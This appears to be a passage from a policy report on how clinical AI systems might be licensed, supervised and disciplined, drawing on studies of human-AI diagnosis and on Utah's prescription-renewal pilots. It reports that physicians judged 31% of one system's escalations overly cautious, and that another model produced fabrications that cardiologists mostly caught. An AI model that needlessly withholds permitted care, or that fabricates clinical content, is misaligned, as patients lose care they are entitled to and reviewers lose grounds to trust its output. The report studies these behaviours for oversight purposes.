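The AMA wants physicians to stay in charge permanently. Its delegates adopted a policy that AI should assist and not decide autonomously, and that physicians should oversee any use of it in patient care, according to an AMA press release. A framework it published with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026 gives physicians the job of balancing competing risks in light of each patient's circumstances and preferences. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*).

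This argument is most convincing when the right answer depends on what the patient wants. An 85-year-old who has fallen twice may prefer slightly high blood pressure to the risk of another fall. The argument is less convincing as a reason to have a doctor approve every dose change, because a doctor who reads only a summary doesn't know that preference either. The AMA also has an interest in the matter, since it represents doctors, whose work autonomous systems would take over.

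### Clinicians, AI and both together

Emanuel and colleagues draw on a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than AI, but adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation when AI was better.

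In one of the experiments, AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and people using the AI with 69%. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI's advice. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, which is also how a supervised licence would work. The experiments date from before mid-2023, so they mostly involved older kinds of AI.

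The best-known early trial with a language model is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). It gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half of the physicians could use GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

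Later designs have helped clinicians more. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial, tested a model customised to compare its reasoning with the clinician's and criticise both. Clinicians scored 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources when they saw the AI's opinion first, and 6.8 points higher when they gave their own first. In a 2026 trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists who worked with Google's AMIE system made fewer errors overall. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, and the investigators found that cardiologists caught these in most cases. Of the studies here, this trial gives the best evidence that an expert with enough time can be a safeguard, although it did not test AMIE alone.

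Attempts to pool the newer studies have been inconclusive. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies. Two measured diagnostic accuracy, and their combined result is too imprecise to rule out either a large gain or a large loss. In studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians working with AI did not consistently outperform it.

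### What happened in real clinics

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied real patients rather than written cases, over 660 visits to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then read a language model's comments and could revise the plan. A physician examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. For 491 of the visits, the physician also rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was written after the model's comments.

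The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescribing for 54% of patients. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, while the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement.

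This complicates remote supervision. If Bergman's rural clinic has no doctors, its reviewers, like the academics, will judge a plan by notes that the system wrote. They may approve a well-argued plan without knowing that the patient left something out or that the system failed to ask.

In Kenya, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested software that comments automatically on a clinician's records during a visit. Their trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, to work with or without it. Among 9,347 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

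*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of a similar tool at the same chain of clinics, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The new trial also found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans on paper. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji uses the new trial to warn that improving a measurable process does not necessarily improve patients' health, and he makes the same objection to the studies Emanuel and colleagues cite.

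The officers also often failed to follow good advice fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the software had raised its most serious alert, and rated 92% of its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts judged that 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Here the software was checking the clinician, but a supervisor who overrides an AI system has to make the same judgement about whose opinion to trust.

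### Wrong advice accepted, right advice refused

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for it in 44 physicians who had just completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group that received unaltered suggestions.

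The adjusted difference in scores was 14 points across all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, scores on those fell by about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

Experience helps clinicians catch an AI system's errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. A real product would hopefully be wrong less often, but a long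 run of correct answers would also give its reviewers more reason to stop checking.

Clinicians can also trust an AI system too little. At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a study of 227 radiologists. The AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of the radiologists on one measure, yet giving them its results did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its answers too little weight. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would make them less likely to accept a system's wrong answers, but probably also more likely to discount its correct ones.

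Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the system's reasoning, an obvious remedy, made no significant difference on average. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations.

### Where the combination helps

Writing is one task that people and AI seem to do well together. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports how health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations for families of intensive care patients. An estimated 85% of ratings were at least 4 for AI drafts that a physician had revised, compared with 65% for text by physicians alone and 53% for text by AI alone. A physician can improve one sentence of a draft and keep the rest, but someone reviewing a dose change mostly has to accept or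 reject it.

For diagnosis, it helps to collect opinions from doctors and AI models independently. Researchers led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development simulated groups of doctors and AI models, using over 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Mixed groups were the most accurate because doctors were often right when the models were wrong, and vice versa, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. But a supervisor who sees the AI's answer first may repeat its error.

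However, a review of 52 clinical studies by Peng Liu and colleagues, whose abstract Fitton (2025) reproduces in *Nature: Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found larger gains when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case before seeing the output. The review and the Max Planck study may both be right, because the study's simulated groups combined several opinions by a rule rather than leaving one person to choose. In supervised deployment, recording the clinician's decision before they see the AI's output at least lets the regulator compare the two fairly, even if it leads to slightly worse decisions.

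Clinicians and AI can also divide the cases. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the X-rays it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, with AI advice only when the clinicians are unsure. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, software sent most mammograms to one radiologist instead of the usual two, and only those at highest risk to two. The AI-supported group had 29% more cancers detected, with 44% fewer readings. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial is better evidence for focusing radiologists' attention on the cases that need it than for removing radiologists.

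For the blood-pressure licence, that would mean clinicians spend less time on routine dose changes and more on the patients the system hands over. This works only if the system identifies the difficult cases, which tests have found language models do unreliably.

### Reviewers can lose their skills

A reviewer who rarely makes the decision may become worse at judging it. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

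The study was observational, and differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. But the doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months. Emanuel and colleagues cite such deskilling as a reason to expect AI's lead to grow. Emanuel also told Southwick that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during a power cut or cyberattack. A licence could require reviewers to maintain those skills by treating patients without the system for part of each week.

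### What Utah would count as review

Utah's draft law of November 2026 tries to rule out reviews that exist only on paper. For a review to count as meaningful, the clinician must not only check the specific output before it reaches the patient but also have the authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes five practices, as Nonalgorithmic explains:

- checking only a sample of the outputs
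- looking at an output only once the patient already has it
- verifying nothing more than that the software worked or that someone filled in the paperwork
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge each one

Several forms of supervision described so far would fail this test. The collaborative protocol of Morrell and colleagues requires a check of every tenth prescription, which is a sample. A clinician who watches an AI conversation and can interrupt it is in the fourth category. Utah's pilot requires physicians to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a sample of roughly 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The sampling phase, which the pilot had not yet reached in November 2026, would not count as meaningful review.

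The draft allows these arrangements but treats a system under them as directive or autonomous, which means it needs a sandbox agreement. That seems right, because the state can learn from a sample how often the system errs, but reviewing a sample cannot protect the nine patients in ten whose prescriptions nobody checked.

The first four exclusions are easy to inspect. To enforce the fifth, an inspector needs to know how many cases one person can really check.

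### One reviewer's day

Suppose the blood-pressure system makes one decision a month for each of 10,000 patients. With 21 working days in a month, that is about 476 decisions a day. A reviewer who spends seven hours a day on nothing else has about 53 seconds for each decision.

| Cases a day | Time for each | Average wait between errors if the system makes one in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.5 minutes | 25 working days |
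| 84 | 5 minutes | 12 working days |
| 140 | 3 minutes | 7 working days |
| 476 | 53 seconds | 2 working days |

To check a dose change, the reviewer has to look at the home readings, the medicine list, the latest potassium and kidney results, the date of the last change and the patient's conversation with the app. If this takes three minutes, one reviewer can check at most 140 cases a day, and the clinic needs between three and four reviewers. A single reviewer with 53 seconds per case has to skip something, and the easiest to skip is the conversation, where the patient mentioned the ibuprofen.

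Diagnosis takes longer. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 spent about 8.7 minutes on each written case, which would allow 48 cases a day. In the Kenyan trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes. If reviewing an AI system's diagnosis takes nearly as long as making one, the clinic gains little capacity, and its managers will want to give each reviewer more cases.

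The low price adds to that pressure. A renewal in the Utah pilot costs $4, according to Dinsmore. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, the entire fee would cover 96 seconds of review and leave nothing to pay for the software.

Even a reviewer with enough time may lose concentration. At five minutes a case, someone checking a system that errs once in 10,000 decisions would see an error about twice a year. A hospital could test whether its reviewers are alert by planting wrong decisions among the real ones and intercepting any they approve. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If a reviewer catches 25 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 36% and 64%. If a second clinician then examined the reviewer's overrides, the hospital could estimate both *c* and *f* for its own staff. Without those estimates, a regulator cannot tell whether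 a clean record means that the system is safe or that the reviewers were not paying attention.

### Supervising a resident and supervising software

A resident who orders the wrong antibiotic hears why and usually does not repeat the mistake. As the resident learns, the supervisor can gradually step back. A deployed model does not normally learn when a clinician overrides it. The company has to collect the override, decide whether the clinician was right, and then change the instructions, the safety rules or the model. If the company makes the change, every clinic gets the improvement at once, but the new version has less evidence behind it than the old one.

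Residents can also explain their choices, and a supervisor can ask a follow-up question to check whether they understood the problem or guessed. A language model will give reasons on request, but those reasons may not reflect how it arrived at the answer. The cardiologists who worked with AMIE found that it corrected its fabrications when they asked about them. That is useful, but they had to suspect an error first. A model that changes its answer easily when challenged may also abandon a correct one.

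The comparison with a physician assistant has a similar weakness. A physician who supervises an assistant for years learns what that person does well and when they tend to ask for help. A reviewer of AI output often sees recommendations all stated with equal confidence, and may be sued over an error they missed.

A clinician can test an AI system in a way that isn't possible with a resident, by running the same case a hundred times and changing one detail each time, such as how the patient mentions a painkiller. For dangers that somebody has thought of, an hour of this testing may protect more patients than approving another 12 routine dose changes.

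## What has happened where AI systems were allowed to act alone?

Regulators have let a few AI systems give patients results that no clinician has checked, mostly in narrow screening tasks. Utah's prescribing pilots have attracted more attention, but in the best-known one a practitioner was still authorising every request in November 2026. Most of the evidence about AI systems acting alone therefore comes from software that reads images. So far, the Utah pilots are more useful as evidence of how a state writes such a permission and what happens when its doctors object.

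### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, often before the patient notices anything, and cause blindness. Most people with diabetes should have their eyes checked every year or two, but many don't. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, lets a primary care office do the check itself. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software analyses the images. The patient should see an eye specialist if it detects more than mild disease, and otherwise be tested again in 12 months.

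The FDA's 2018 authorisation covers use with a specified camera in adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. The agency warned against using the software on people with symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters, people who have had laser treatment or surgery on the retina, and pregnant women, whose disease can progress quickly. The software detects only diabetic eye disease, so a patient with a negative result may still have glaucoma.

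Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and colleagues published the pivotal trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of eye photography ran the cameras after a short training course. The company froze the software before the trial began. Specialist photographers also took more detailed images of each participant, and a reading centre at the University of Wisconsin graded those images without seeing the software's result.

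Among the 819 people with both results, the software missed 25 of the 198 who had the disease and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 who did not. The investigators had recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes, and after correcting for this they reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Both exceeded the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%, although the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to 81.8%.

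At those rates, if 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would find 87 of them, miss 13 and unnecessarily refer 84 other people, about half of everyone referred. Patients can tolerate these errors because the disease usually progresses slowly, another test is due within a year, and a referral from LumineticsCore, which acts alone but never starts treatment, leads to an examination by a person.

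Later studies mostly concern whether people get tested. In a 2024 trial in *Nature Communications*, Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, to an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. All of the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw a specialist. The trial was too short to show whether fewer of the AI group would lose their sight, and its participants were younger than the patients the system was authorised to examine.

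Measured accuracy also depends on how the disease is defined. When Amber van der Heijden and colleagues tested an earlier European version in Dutch diabetes care, its sensitivity was 91% under one grading system and 68% under another.

Clinics have been slow to adopt AI retinal screening since it was authorised. Kevin Wu and colleagues counted about 15,000 American insurance claims for it up to mid-2023, in a country where more than 30 million people have diabetes.

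### Normal chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which writes the final report on a chest X-ray by itself if it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. Radiologists read all the other X-rays.

Louis Plesner and colleagues tested the software on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals and published the results in *Radiology* in 2023. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, or 99.1%, while the radiologists' original reports had identified about 72%. It reached that rate by leaving most of the normal images to radiologists too, and would have reported only 120 of the 429 by itself, about 8% of the total workload.

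The study simulated autonomy on old images, so it can't show what happens when radiologists stop looking at images the software clears. But it shows one way to make autonomy safer, which is to let the system act only on its easiest cases and accept a small reduction in radiologists' workload.

### What Utah permitted

The sandbox agreement with Doctronic is mainly a promise not to enforce certain rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiated it, and the state's Division of Professional Licensing also had to sign. The division agreed not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, or against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a prescription that the AI system renewed. Doctronic must keep to the terms, all other law still applies, and patients can still sue.

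Once the system has verified the patient and the prescription, it asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If it decides a renewal is appropriate, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer the case to a Doctronic physician, and the patient can ask for one at any point.

The agreement sets three stages of review.

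| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and all escalated cases each quarter |

The state has since slowed this down. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after physicians review 250 prescriptions in that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The drug list sorts medicines into at least nine classes, from eye drops to antidepressants. If those classes are the groups, physicians must review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can leave stage 1. The office must also approve each move to stage 2.

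The signed agreement lists the measures for each stage but sets no passing score for any of them. The measures include how often physicians agree with the system, how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy and, at stage 3, a customer satisfaction score. Another is the share of requests the system approves, which measures output more than safety. The office therefore has to decide after the results arrive how much agreement is enough.

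The evidence before launch was also rather indirect. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The study covered urgent care rather than renewals of long-term medicines, and the company's two founders were among its authors. In Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), critics objected that the state had publicised an agreement rate of over 99% from company data that had not been peer-reviewed.

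The October 2025 agreement requires adequate "financial resources" but doesn't mention malpractice insurance. The office now says that, before enrolling any patients, every participating company must either self-insure or hold malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI. In May 2026 the office also proposed that Doctronic delete a statement in its terms of service that the company could not be held liable for malpractice.

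### The drug list meets its critics

Utah chose prescription renewals because they seemed low-risk, and it relied heavily on the list of eligible drugs to keep the risk low. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the list excluded controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Clinical experts removed several riskier medicines before launch.

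But the original list still contained flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. It also contained three medicines that prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding, as well as the diuretic chlorthalidone. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office proposed changes in May 2026:

- remove flecainide, and possibly similar drugs
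- ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before each renewal of the anti-clotting drugs, and send any "yes" to a physician
- require a blood test within 30 days of the first chlorthalidone renewal, and a visit to a physician at day 90
- bar the system from renewing short, tapering courses of steroids

Chlorthalidone thus moved from a list of drugs that supposedly needed no routine monitoring to a rule that required it. Doctronic has since dropped flecainide and butalbital, a potentially addictive barbiturate in a headache medicine. These corrections were sensible and came while physicians were still reviewing every renewal. They also show that clinicians outside the original review could find problems by reading the list.

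The office was less strict about medical records. It acknowledged that a full record matters most in long-term treatment, because a patient's kidney function, blood pressure or mood may have changed since the last prescription. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not the blood test result that should have stopped the prescription. Even so, the office recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and ask those who refuse both why.

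The office reasoned that a strict rule would add little safety, because the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most, and that the pilot would produce useful data. It warned that such a rule might shut out the people the pilot could help most, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also argued that several existing ways of renewing a prescription rely on similarly limited information. Doctors often approve renewals with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency supply without the prescriber's authorisation. The comparison with doctors is reasonable, but the one with pharmacists is weaker, because an emergency supply covers a gap until the patient can reach a prescriber, while a renewal by Doctronic replaces the prescriber's decision.

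### The first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the pilot's first five months of results, which Utah published in May 2026. The system recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a physician. Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%, which a second physician then reviewed. For 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians considered renewal appropriate.

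The 97% figure is biased in the system's favour. The second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so this review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the second physician had also reviewed the other 91%, they would probably have questioned some of those cases.

The published percentages also didn't include the number of cases they were based on. The 3% that neither physician was ready to approve would be seven or eight renewals in a group of 250, and 300 a month in a service that renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month. A request for more information isn't the same as a harmful error, but at stage 2 the system would send those renewals to the pharmacy before any physician had looked at them.

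Physicians considered 31% of the system's escalations, or about 9% of all requests, overly cautious. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state's AI office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" for a new system and says it isn't rushing to reduce it. But Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the existing agreement rates will come from a more cautious system than the one in use.

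About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company had rated the system's disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate risks at most. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found some vulnerabilities, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measures of it for later stages.

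A good safety record at stage 1 reflects the system and its reviewers together. Only stage 2 would show how the system performs by itself, and the state has been slow to move to it. In July 2026 Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but Tanner found that the pilot was still at stage 1 on 4 November. The original 12 months had ended in October, so the office had presumably extended the agreement.

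### The medical board objects

In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story, the chair of Utah's medical board, the family physician Alan Smith, says its members learned about the pilot from news reports in January, after it had started. He summarises what officials told them as "And no, you don't have a say in it."

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter recommending that the state suspend the program immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because somebody has to consider the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

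The state refused the next day. The reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), pointed out that a physician was approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the AI office could cancel it at any time. The department described the board's role as advisory and complained that board members had written their letter outside a public meeting.

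The board dealt with that complaint on 21 May. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a unanimous vote to ratify the letter. Two members who had declined to sign it were present. At the same meeting, the board found that a physician on probation had not complied with its conditions and voted to support suspending their licence. The division makes the formal decision in both kinds of case. But a board vote is a normal step in disciplining a doctor, whereas the AI office had launched the pilot without telling the board.

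The state had the better argument about the immediate danger, since no renewal could reach a pharmacy without a physician's approval. But the board's case looks stronger on the substance, because barely two weeks later the state proposed removing one drug and adding blood tests and physician visits for others. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, then took a similar position in a June letter to the board's chair. It objected to any system that approves renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

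The board and the office have since begun to cooperate. The board set up an AI working group, and the office now presents proposals to it before approving them. National bodies could offer the board little help at first. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) of 18 June record representatives of the Federation of State Medical Boards saying that their guidance treated AI as a tool to assist clinicians, and that they had written none for autonomous use.

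### What the FDA did

By July 2026 the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. Utah says its agreements waive only state rules and do not affect the FDA's powers.

The state has not judged whether the software is an unauthorised device, because that is a federal matter, and the FDA has not assessed it for this use. A later FDA commissioner could take a different view. LumineticsCore had to complete a trial with agreed targets before it could tell any patient to come back in a year, but Doctronic's system could enter supervised use without a trial of renewals, even though its list included a drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm.

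### Psychiatric drugs, acne and exercise

Utah has signed similar agreements with other companies. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health's pilot covers only renewals of psychiatric medicines that are not controlled substances, such as common antidepressants. It lasts 12 months and also starts with human review. August AI has a renewal pilot too. The drug lists in the three renewal pilots range from about 20 to about 200 medicines.

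Nolla Health's pilot, which Utah approved in October 2026, goes further because its AI system can diagnose acne and start treatment. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

The AI office describes stricter rules, under which two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss none of its mandatory stopping points across hundreds of cases. Even a perfect record in 500 cases could not rule out a miss rate of 0.6%, but these requirements are a clear improvement on the Doctronic agreement, which had no numerical standard.

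Nolla's system may prescribe only skin creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe tablets or hormones, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects. It must refuse or hand over anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

Whether a system writes new prescriptions or only renews old ones is a poor guide to risk by itself. Nolla's system writes new prescriptions for acne, while Doctronic's only renews old ones, but its list includes anti-clotting drugs. Acne is probably the better place to start, because patients can see for themselves whether it is improving, and the wrong cream is more likely to irritate the skin than to put someone in hospital.

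Expect Fitness has permission for an AI system that assesses patients and guides them through physical therapy exercises. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on to Utah's programme, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

### How close is this to a licence?

The AI office is partly right to say that its agreements do not license companies to practise a regulated profession. Bressman was also partly right in telling the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given something non-human a medical licence, "whether or not we want to call it that".

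| | Physician | LumineticsCore | Doctronic's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All of medicine, though hospitals narrow it | One disease in certain adults | Renewals of about 190 drugs |
| Test before use | National examinations | Trial with targets set in advance | Clinicians' review of the company's plan |
| Supervised start | Residency | None | Physician approval of every renewal |
| End date | Regular renewal | None | 12 months, unless extended |
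| Who can stop it | The state, usually after a hearing | FDA | The AI office, at any time |

Utah's pilot has a more precisely defined scope than a physician's licence and a stricter end date. The company has to ask for more time, and the office can end an agreement without giving a reason, whereas a physician would be entitled to a hearing. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, including the staged review. But she warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

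The most obvious omission is an independent examination. Doctronic supplied the study behind its application, employs the physicians who review its system, and reports the results to the state. The office has begun an independent evaluation of the data and will send new proposals to outside evaluators, who could test every prescription-renewal system on the same set of simulated patients.

There are also no common standards. Nolla's system has a minimum agreement rate, but Doctronic's signed agreement doesn't set one, so a patient can't tell what "approved in Utah" means. Bressman thinks companies are defining their own benchmarks and persuading regulators to accept them. The office replies that it has to approve every benchmark, with advice from clinicians. Even if it does that carefully, it is still settling separate terms with each company, and another state could accept different ones.

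The office with the power to stop a pilot must both protect the public and foster innovation. A five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the renewal programme, according to the Associated Press. To its credit, the office has used its power to tighten the Doctronic pilot. But a regulator may find it hard to cancel a partnership it has announced as groundbreaking, and the clinicians, who have the clearest duty to protect patients, can only advise.

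Utah is considering going further. *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck the State of Utah presented to the medical board, lists "Physician Licensure" among four possible long-term models for regulating clinical AI. Under that model, the FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. The office that presented the slides had about 40 new pilot proposals waiting at the time.

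## How would a licence be monitored, suspended and revoked?

A state that licenses a clinical AI system must be able to notice when the system harms patients, find the cause, choose a sanction and enforce it. It also has to find care for the people who relied on the system. Medical boards have done this with doctors for more than a century, and the FDA has done it with devices for about fifty years. Both still depend largely on other people to report harm.

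### How boards learn about dangerous doctors

Boards investigate complaints and reports from patients, health professionals, hospitals, government agencies and other boards, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline*. Some boards also investigate any doctor who has had a certain number of malpractice settlements within a set period.

Most complaints go no further than the first stage. The Medical Board of California (2025) received 9,707 complaints in the 2024–25 financial year, and its complaint unit closed 7,584, for reasons that included insufficient evidence, no jurisdiction and no reply from the complainant. At the end of June 2026, this stage took 162 days on average, according to the board's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026).

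State medical boards rarely take serious disciplinary action against doctors. In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a report for Public Citizen, Oshel and Steinbrook counted revocations, suspensions, restrictions and similar actions, but left out probation because it often hardly affects a doctor's practice. Boards took 1,196 serious actions in 2023. The average rate for 2021 to 2023 was 0.81 a year per 1,000 licensed physicians, and state rates ranged from 1.82 in Ohio to 0.17 in neighbouring Indiana. Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think Ohio's doctors are worse, so they attribute the difference to the boards.

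Many disciplinary actions against doctors have little to do with clinical skill. Negligence accounted for 29% of them in the five most populous states, according to CIDRAP's *Medical boards almost never discipline doctors who peddle false COVID claims*. If a state licensed 100 AI systems and disciplined them at the average rate for doctors, it would take serious action about once every 12 years.

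Hospitals must check the federal registry of sanctions and malpractice payments when a doctor applies for privileges and every two years afterwards, according to the National Practitioner Data Bank's *Hospitals* page. But the registry holds only what others send it. Hospitals must report when they revoke or restrict a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days over competence or conduct. Almost half had never reported a case by December 2007, according to Public Citizen. The figure was still about 45% in 2023, according to Coronis Health (2023), a billing company that attributes it to the federal agency in charge of the registry.

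State boards don't always act on the reports they receive. Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them* found 10,672 physicians whose hospitals had restricted or revoked their privileges between 1990 and 2009. For 55% of them, no state had taken action against their licence.

### What recalls show about AI devices

The FDA's nearest equivalent to discipline is the recall, in which a maker withdraws a product or corrects it on site. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events affecting 60 of them (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events.

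Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion reported for all 510(k) devices. Most of the AI devices (96.6%) got through their first year without a recall, while some were recalled many times. Still, a licensing authority should probably watch a new system most closely in its first months.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, studied much the same devices and found a weaker link. Of 903 devices, 43 were recalled, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall, but the interval around that estimate includes zero.

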